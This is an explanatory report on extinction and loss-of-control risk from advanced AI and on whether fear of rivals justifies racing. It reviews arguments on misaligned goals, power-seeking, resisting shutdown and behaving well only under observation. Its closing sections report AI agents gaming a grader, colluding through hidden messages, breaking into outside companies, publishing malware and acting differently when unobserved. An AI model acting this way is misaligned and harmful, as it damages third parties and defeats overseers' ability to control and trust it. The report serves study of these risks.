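# Extinction risk from advanced AI, and whether fear of a rival can justify racing to build it

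## The dispute and its terms

Many researchers who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could kill everyone or take control of events away from humans. The companies and governments behind the work often answer that if they stopped, someone less careful would build it instead. This dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on the social network X.

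Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from enormous quantities of text, images and code. His posts of 8 September reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

### Coxon's argument and the replies to it

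Coxon wrote that AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to hack anything and to "acquire real power and resources". He said that the people building them believe they could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that he had heard executives and senior researchers express a fear in private that they tone down for the press. In his account, many staff at OpenAI keep building because they have not absorbed what is at stake, while staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but build anyway because they believe that no one else will act responsibly.

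Coxon's objection to this reasoning is that trying to make a superhuman system safe at racing speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he thought that better ones might well exist. In July, OpenAI had announced that one of its unreleased models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Coxon thought that such warnings had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down. Preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models. He also questioned whether a private company had the authority to take a gamble of this size, writing that it was not one to launch from an office chat.

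The demand for extraordinary confidence puts the burden of proof on the builders. Coxon needs to show only that the companies cannot rule out successful coordination. A defender of Anthropic can answer that stopping is also risky. If Anthropic stops, a careless rival may build the system and endanger everyone, and nobody can be extraordinarily confident that this will not happen. Much of the dispute is about whether a company that abstains must meet the same standard of proof as one that builds.

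Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote, "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and surveys of AI researchers have given similar figures. He said Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...", and the company was not clearly on track to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks also said more senior employees were more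 concerned.

These statements are good evidence of what people inside the companies believe but much weaker evidence that the belief is true, as critics immediately said. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no documents, no examples of warnings that managers had ignored and no legislation. The journalist Ian Krietzberg, whom she quotes, noted that everything Coxon disclosed about the companies was already public. The complaint weakens the charge that the companies are behaving irresponsibly, because a charge about conduct needs examples. It does less to weaken the argument about the burden of proof, which relies on reasons the companies give openly.

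Coxon has narrowed the charge. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared what would come later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners", and he thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. So he largely accepts the company's claim to be more careful than its chief rival, but denies that this is enough. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still holds shares in OpenAI. His departure is hard to reconcile with some sceptics' view that talk of extinction is a way for AI companies to make their products seem all-powerful.

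### Earlier warnings

The fear was at least a decade old by then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Coxon read at school. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the leading laboratories carried on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the proposal "made little sense back then". He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to study in the time gained. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google over the dangers of AI. The same month the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit,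 published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, all signed it and went on building AI. By July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

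### Terms for the technology and the danger

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost all cognitive work. Coxon's warning is about superintelligence. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough"* (2026), he said that AI is safe for people to use today and that the threat comes as it grows more powerful. One way to reach superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work to build more capable AI. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this had begun across the industry.

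Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned, however capable it is. The Hugging Face attack is an example. In Amodei's description, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task, and they tried to hack into the "grader" scoring their performance. An aligned system can also be dangerous, because its makers or users may intend harm.

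In this report, extinction means that every human dies, and an extinction-level risk is a chance of this too large to neglect. This definition has no set threshold. Hubinger's figure of 10% is clearly above any reasonable threshold, but people can disagree about whether a chance of one in ten thousand is too large to neglect.

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to make its overthrow impossible would qualify, even if it killed nobody.

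Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. People may survive it. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and possibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If engineers could neither shut out nor correct such a swarm, but hospitals and power stations kept working, humans would have lost control of much of what they depend on without anyone dying. If they regained control of the network after a year, the loss would not be permanent, so it would not be an existential catastrophe either. Extinction can also happen without a prior loss of control. For example, a small group might use an obedient system to design a pathogen that kills everyone.

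People who warn about AI do not always mean the same event or the same period. Hubinger wrote of AI killing all humans. Marks, as quoted by the computer scientist Cal Newport, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which includes some futures with survivors. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, about four years away, and Hubinger of the next ten years. A probability given for one event and period therefore cannot be used for another.

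### Terms for competition and restraint

Racing means developing AI faster, and with less caution, than one would if no rival were developing it. A company that would move just as quickly without rivals is not racing, but outsiders can rarely observe what it would have done alone. Marks named two motives for racing, commercial pressure and fear of a less responsible competitor. Only the fear looks like a moral reason to continue. A company that races for market share may be acting rationally, but it cannot claim to be protecting anyone by doing so.

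Unilateral restraint is slowing or stopping without any promise that rivals will do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic both showed limited restraint of this kind in the summer of 2026, when each paused some evaluations after its models had broken into outside systems. But Nolan reported that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, who has proposed a plan for it, says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A moratorium is an agreed or imposed stop to a kind of AI development until stated conditions are met. The temporary ban that Coxon mentioned would be a moratorium if it came with such conditions. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in the week of the resignation and announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.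 Pacing and moratoriums can both bind rivals, a protection that a company gives up when it restrains itself alone.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Bostrom's book brought the term into the debate. If the first developer of superintelligence gains such an advantage, coming second may mean permanent subjection, and a government might accept great danger to avoid that. If the lead would be smaller or would soon fade, whoever comes second would lose sales, prestige or some military strength. Those losses are serious, but it is much harder to justify risking everyone's death to avoid them.

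### Three separate claims

Public argument about AI racing often conflates three claims. The risk claim, a forecast, is that advanced AI carries an extinction-level risk. The competition claim, a description of incentives, is that rivalry makes restraint unattractive to each developer, even one that fears the result. The justification claim, a moral principle, is that fear of a rival does not justify creating a risk of extinction. A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the other two.

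Someone can accept the risk claim and still favour building quickly, which is close to the view that Coxon attributes to Anthropic. Amodei writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November 2026 he added a further reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it, unlike the fixed odds of a dice roll. If that is right, a careful developer might lower the total danger by taking part. Amodei now wants the industry to slow down, but someone could accept all of these arguments and conclude that the careful developer should go as fast as it can.

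Someone else might accept the risk claim and reject the competition claim. On this view, a developer who understood the danger would not want to win, since the winner would die with everyone else. Developers would race only because they didn't believe in the danger, and better evidence would stop them. Smith's call to make China "properly scared" of AI fits this view, because it assumes that fear would change what China does. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, expects the reverse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that he compared the race to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

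The case against racing does not depend on the risk of extinction. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the present contest for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and that regulation determines which uses are profitable. The same reasoning would apply to a medicine or a social network. A reader who thinks extinction is far-fetched could accept this argument, and could add that hurried companies release insecure products and waste capital.

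The justification claim can also stand alone, because it is conditional. The claim is that if an act creates a real chance of killing everyone, the prospect of a rival doing the same is not a sufficient excuse. A person who thinks AI poses no such chance can accept this principle, apply it to engineered viruses and consider it irrelevant to AI. Accepting the principle also doesn't commit anyone to a view on whether holding back in fact puts a developer at a disadvantage against competitors.

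Public replies to Coxon differ in which of his claims they dispute. According to a ChinaTechNews profile, *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called talk of "armageddon" irresponsible, and China dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. Both Huang and China dispute the risk claim without addressing the moral question. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, so their remaining disagreement is about what a company may do about a danger they both see.

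Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes the companies' position as a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone, because stopping hands the lead to whoever worries least. This competition claim may well explain why frightened people keep building, but it does not show that building is permissible. Coxon's case against the companies rests on the risk claim and on some version of the justification claim. His case would lose little if he were wrong about competition, because a company that could easily stop would have even less excuse for going on.

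## The argument that advanced AI could kill everyone or take control

Bostrom and others worked out the case for the risk claim years before anyone had built a chatbot like ChatGPT, and later writers have adapted it to the way companies now train AI. It usually runs as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that are highly capable and that pursue goals.
2. Training will not reliably give these systems the goals their makers intend.
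3. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Humans will not stop such a system in time.
5. The result will be extinction or a lasting loss of control.

This argument is about misaligned systems, so it doesn't cover people who use an obedient system to kill. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do it first. A reader who finds the argument about misalignment weak may therefore still think AI is very dangerous.

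### Building capable systems that pursue goals

Here, a system pursues a goal if it keeps steering events towards some outcome and changes its plans when something gets in the way, whether or not it has feelings. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the argument by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, gives the chess program Stockfish as an example. Stockfish keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does, but it drops any plan that stops working. MIRI thinks that long tasks in the wider world require the same combination of persistence and flexibility. An AI system that spends weeks on an engineering project will meet unforeseen obstacles, and it will finish only if it keeps trying and can find ways round them. Companies are trying to build such systems because they would be very useful.

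Carlsmith's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defined the dangerous kind of system more exactly. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It also makes and carries out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what gaining power over humans would achieve. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system can be worse than humans at many things, so it need not be a superintelligence.

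Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that companies would have no strong incentive to build APS systems, because collections of specialised tools might handle most tasks. Companies have since tried to build them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes a model that he thinks could be only a year or two away. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

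The speed at which such systems will improve is easier to doubt. Many warnings assume that AI will soon improve itself at an accelerating rate. Whether it can depends on how much more capable AI becomes as research effort grows. If AI does all the research on AI, and each doubling of the total research effort more than doubles the AI's ability, each doubling takes less time than the last, but if ability less than doubles, each takes longer. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), gives reasons to expect the slower course. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later improvements take more effort. A process also can't go faster than its slowest part, so even an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human has to wait for a factory to make its chips.

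In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a test in which leading AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They think AI does much better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones, and that the gap is growing. This is a good reason to doubt that AI can yet run a research programme by itself, but a weaker reason to doubt that it speeds up human researchers, and that speedup is enough for self-improvement to begin.

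Neither objection gives much reason to doubt that someone will eventually build a dangerous system. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction people expect AI to take from its expected speed and scale, and this step of the argument depends only on the direction. Carlsmith deliberately avoided relying on a sudden leap. Speed matters more later in the argument, because it determines how long humans have to notice a problem and respond.

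### Why training may produce the wrong goals

Engineers train a modern AI system using a procedure that scores its behaviour and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the scores improve. They do not write its goals directly, and nobody can reliably determine its goals from those numbers, so MIRI describes such systems as "grown" rather than designed.

The scores may reward the wrong thing. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI, Amodei among them, trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which boats earn by hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward misspecification or specification gaming. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes it as technically satisfying the instructions but violating the intention behind them.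 The agents that tried to hack their grader during the Hugging Face attack did something similar.

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when it is scored correctly, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a game in which an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the far right. Reaching the coin and reaching the far right had earned identical scores in training, so the agent could not have learned from the scores which goal its makers meant. Better scoring can fix reward misspecification, but it can fix goal misgeneralisation only if the training situations distinguish the two goals, and nobody can include every situation that a powerful system will meet.

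MIRI thinks evolution did the same to humans. Natural selection favoured whoever left the most descendants, but our ancestors came to want sweet and fatty food. That taste was once a good guide to nutrition and now leads people to eat junk. An obvious weakness of the analogy is that nobody supervised human evolution, whereas developers choose the training data, watch the results and can start again. Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees, who did nothing to steer the evolution of the humans who now control their fate.

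Carlsmith also thinks that a system with imperfect goals might be safe enough if it wouldn't seek power in unintended ways in the situations it actually meets. Whether it would depends on its abilities and surroundings as well as its goals. For example, a system that would steal if it could access a bank account does no harm if it never gets access. He finds it plausible that developers could make a lot of progress by training hard against any power-seeking they observe.

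However, developers can train only against what they observe. MIRI warns that if they reject systems whose reasoning looks dangerous, they may end up with systems whose dangerous reasoning is harder to see. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists, as one precondition of the danger, that some systems will know they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. A system with that knowledge and the wrong goal could behave well until its developers release it. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but would require fairly specific conditions. The system would have to care about what happens after training, gain enough from release to make pretending worthwhile, and escape detection by people looking for exactly this. His caution was reasonable in 2021, but companies now train systems for longer and longer tasks, which makes it more likely that a system will act with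 later events in mind.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

Suppose a company gives an AI system the goal of keeping its warehouses full. The shelves may empty if someone switches the system off or gives it a different goal. It could buy stock in advance with more money, and predict demand better with more computing power. A system that plans well enough to work this out has a reason to resist shutdown, protect its goal and acquire resources, although nobody asked it to and it has no fear of death. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to cure cancer or win an election. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out this idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom named it instrumental convergence, because very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones.

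Suppose an AI system can bring about any of 100 outcomes, 99 of which require it to keep running. The other is what happens if someone switches it off. If the system's favourite is equally likely to be any of the 100, there is a 99% chance that it will prefer to keep running. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves more general results of this kind for idealised agents that always take the best available action. The 99% figure assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, but developers do not choose goals at random, and they can train a system to accept shutdown. The calculation is therefore a better guide to a system whose training has failed than to one whose training has mostly worked.

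A goal alone is also not enough to make a system seek power. The chess program Stockfish plays to win but has never tried to obtain a faster computer, because it models only the chessboard. This is why Carlsmith included strategic awareness in his definition.

Amodei doubts that training leads to power-seeking as reliably as pessimists believe. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz's critical commentary on the essay, quotes Amodei as saying that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. Amodei thinks they assume that an AI model is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and cares only about the consequences for that goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically more complicated, with a range of human-like motives learned from human writing.

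Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that the number of goals is irrelevant. He thinks a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would behave just like one that wanted only paperclips. This answers only half of Amodei's objection, because Amodei is also talking about how a system pursues its goals. A person may want money for a hundred purposes and still not rob a bank, and a model that has learned scruples from human writing might be similar. Mowshowitz answers that psychological complexity is a way of coping with limited ability, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would drop it and act optimally. He says the same happens to humans who become advanced enough in a narrow field. But surgeons do not lose their scruples as they become more skilful, so his comparison is better evidence about how competent an advanced AI would be than about how it would treat people.

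Amodei still accepts a "more moderate" version of the argument, in which training produces many odd behaviours, some of them will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. He calls the combination of "intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability" plausible and a recipe for existential danger. In this version, some systems will probably seek power, but it is no longer assumed that almost any goal leads to power-seeking. That supports a serious warning but not a confident prediction of disaster.

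### Whether humans would stop it in time

A system that seeks power may fail to get it. Carlsmith writes that a misaligned system might break into computers to run more copies of itself, steal or earn money, hire or blackmail people, and influence politics. He also lists obstacles it would face. A system that outperforms the best individual humans may still lose to a government with its own AI. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, scientific experiments take time, and big industrial projects are hard to hide.

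Carlsmith expects people to respond to early failures. If AI systems stole money or seized infrastructure, companies would recall products and legislators would pass laws. A frightening enough incident might even lead to worldwide bans that now seem out of the question. People have limited their use of technologies before. Nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power, and scientists have refrained, mainly for ethical reasons, from cloning humans.

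He also describes how such a response could fail. Capabilities might rise too fast for anyone to learn from the failures. Safer methods might be more expensive or perform worse, so careful developers would fall behind careless ones. And a misaligned system might behave well long after its release because an open bid for power would not yet be worth the risk.

In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei gives reasons to doubt some people's hope that well-behaved AI systems would keep the others in check, much as rival humans restrain one another. Companies use similar training methods, so their systems may fail in the same way at the same time, and many systems may derive from a few underlying models. If attack is easier than defence, a small fraction of misaligned systems could do great harm even when the rest are good. Mowshowitz adds that human rivalries stay in balance partly because a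 person can be in only one place at a time and eventually dies, neither of which is true of a model that can run as many copies.

Another objection is that humans would see extinction coming. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, argued that every path to extinction includes points where people could intervene. Species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting them or changing their environment, and AI cannot yet do any of these things on its own. People mine its metals, build its power stations and make its chips, and a superintelligence would presumably know that it could not last without them. It could survive without people only once machines ran the whole supply chain, which would require far better robots. AI could also kill a great many people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments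 would first have to build weapons that AI could control.

A checkpoint helps only if people stop at it, and they may not, because each step towards an automated supply chain is likely to be profitable for the firm that takes it and no single step will look like the one that endangers humanity. Richards and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI would manipulate people into building what it needs. They recommend public education and software like that used against phishing, but these would offer only modest protection against a system more persuasive than any human. Their point about AI's dependence on human workers is stronger, but it applies to extinction and not to AI taking control, since an AI that needs workers has a reason to keep them alive and working but no reason to obey them.

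Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will be limited mainly by how fast people and institutions change. Even if AI discovers a drug quickly, for example, clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate species. If they are right, few AI systems will hold much power soon, and people will have time to correct the ones that misbehave.

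That slowness is reassuring about power that humans hand over, since a hospital or an army can decline to give AI a role, but less so about power that a system takes, since a program can break into a hospital's computers without the hospital's approval. Kapoor and colleagues also want a broad set of defences, and say that the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

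### From loss of control to extinction

Humans may survive even if they fail to stop a misaligned system and can no longer correct or replace it. The system may need their labour or have no particular reason to kill them. Carlsmith points out that a system could gain most of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. Developers might also train away any readiness to harm people directly, even if they failed to remove other kinds of power-seeking. Humans might even share power with systems they could not defeat, although Carlsmith doubts this would be stable.

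Extinction also requires that the system have a reason to kill people, or at least no reason to avoid it, and that it be able to reach everyone. It might kill people without hating them, because they threaten to switch it off or because they occupy land and use energy that it could put to another use. It might also kill them as a side effect, by ruining the air, water or farmland they need.

Killing most people would not be enough to cause extinction. Grey and Segerie count harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population as a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. If an AI system still relied on human workers, killing them would also destroy the system. Deliberate extinction therefore looks most likely once machines can maintain themselves, unless a system miscalculates or its goal does not require it to survive.

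Carlsmith is 95% confident that a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived it. He argues that greater intelligence would not necessarily lead AI to see what is right and use its power well. His example is a variant of chess in which each player tries to lose. Making a program more intelligent at this game does not lead it to discover that it should win instead, or reduce poverty. He leaves open whether humans should one day choose to share power with AI, and objects only to systems that force this on them.

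### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith quantified his version of the argument by giving a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
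| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some APS systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until almost all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. This is his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI, including futures in which people survive under AI control. He does not put much weight on the exact figure. When he tries low and high values for the premises, the result ranges from about 1% to 40%.

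For anyone who thinks that APS systems already exist, or are certain to exist soon, the first probability is 100%. If the other probabilities stay the same, the product rises to 7.9%, or to 9.9% if the incentives to build such systems are also certain. But the others should probably change too. When Carlsmith put the chance that alignment would be much harder at only 40%, he was allowing for the possibility that researchers might have 50 years to make progress. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had far less time. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

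Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises gives too low an answer, an error that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One reason is that people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% will arrive at no more than 51% for an argument with three premises, 26% for six and 11% for ten, even if all three arguments lead to the same conclusion.

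People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By the time AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, developers would have ignored many warnings and regulators would have failed. Someone who took that situation seriously might well put the chance of complete disempowerment above 40%. If Carlsmith had raised each of his figures for the difficulty of alignment, the trillion-dollar damage and the final loss of power by 15 percentage points, his answer would have been 12%.

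Carlsmith discusses these problems himself. He also points out that the conclusion could be true even if a premise were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He therefore treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

Someone who instead guesses the final probability directly may guess too high, by overlooking how many things have to happen first. Carlsmith admits that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he talks to about AI were already worried about it. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. On balance, the method probably biased his answer downwards, but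 nobody can calculate by how much.

### Extinction as the default result

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They make a shorter case with four co-authors in *The Problem*, which says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI's research leaders put the probability at more than 90% unless governments step in soon.

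To reach 90% by Carlsmith's method, someone would have to give each of the six premises a probability of more than 98%. Soares objects to the method itself because it treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs many things to happen, and he thinks it more natural to say this of survival. If survival required all three of a set of independent safeguards to work, and each had an even chance of working, humanity would have a one-in-eight chance of surviving. The right picture depends on whether one failure is enough to doom everyone or people can recover from most failures.

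Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not recover if a superintelligence misbehaved. Engineers normally make AI work by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again. This can work with weak systems, but a superintelligence may leave nobody to learn from its failure. Good behaviour in weaker systems is also poor evidence that a superintelligence would behave well, since those systems never had a real chance to take over. MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching.

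*The problem* (2025) also argues that people would almost certainly not survive a superintelligence with the wrong goal, because most states of the world that it might try to bring about are "incompatible with human life". Human life depends on a narrow range of conditions. Most possible temperatures would kill us, for example, and a machine that set the earth's temperature to suit its own purposes would be unlikely to choose one we could survive. So although nobody knows what a superintelligence would do, that is no reason to think good and bad outcomes are equally likely.

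The argument is strong if the system's goals have nothing to do with ours, but much weaker if training gets them partly right. Keeping eight billion people alive would take a tiny share of the resources a superintelligence could command, so even a slight concern for human life might be enough to prevent extinction, though not loss of control. Anyone more than 90% confident of extinction has to believe that training will fail to produce even that much concern. As Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% suggests, someone can think alignment is unsolved without thinking that failure is nearly certain or that it would kill everyone.

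### Losing control without a hostile system

Humans might also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. These needs give ordinary people influence even over institutions that care little about them. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and people will lose much of their influence. Each firm or ministry that replaces its staff may be acting sensibly, and one that refuses may fall behind. The losses can also reinforce one another, because people with less economic power find it harder to win political protection.

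Grey and Segerie call such dangers systemic risks, which arise from the way AI fits into society and do not require any single system to behave badly. They add that people may grow so dependent on AI that they lose the skills to do without it. Extinction would again require a further step, such as companies and armies run by AI competing for land and energy until people could no longer afford to live.

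Gradual disempowerment does not depend on misaligned goals or instrumental convergence, so Amodei's doubts about power-seeking do not apply to it. It could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. The argument from institutions applies more directly, because AI would gain power only as people adopt it, and laws and professional rules can slow adoption. But slow adoption does not prevent gradual disempowerment, which could take several decades. It is unclear whether institutions will keep people in positions of influence when machines would be cheaper.

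States that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what could happen. Their governments need little tax from their citizens, and many give them little say. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

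## The evidence on how large the risk is

When Carlsmith assigned probabilities to his premises in 2021, nobody had seen a capable AI agent break into a company's systems. By the end of 2026, investigators had published detailed accounts of several such break-ins, which are relevant to his earlier premises. There are still no observations of extinction itself, so estimates of its probability have to come from asking people what they believe.

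### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent, a copy of a model working by itself on a computer, received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a hidden string of characters. The instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

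Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, reports that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Others later gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

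The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. They had worked out the hidden strings within hours, but expected the scorer to also check how they had done it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR found that many of the agents joined the attack although they saw it as unethical and outside their task, because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. One agent reasoned that it should not harm a real company without authorisation, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents already using the message board, more than 90% soon joined in.

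OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It attributed the incident to cheating for reward, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. It also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced the cheating.

The members of METR's inquiry acknowledge its limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read most of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the members could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not examine whether the attacking agents would have done worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question for assessing extinction risk.

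### Intrusions by Anthropic's models

Anthropic found four cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, and published an assessment in September 2026. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had set the exercises up wrongly and the models were online. The prompts did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

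Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers replayed the case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model first decided it was on a replica of the entire internet, then realised it was not and stopped. It carried on in most replays, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

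In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but changed its mind after further experiments. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence piece by piece, without giving them the task, those copies were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm if researchers said that no outside observer would see its answer.

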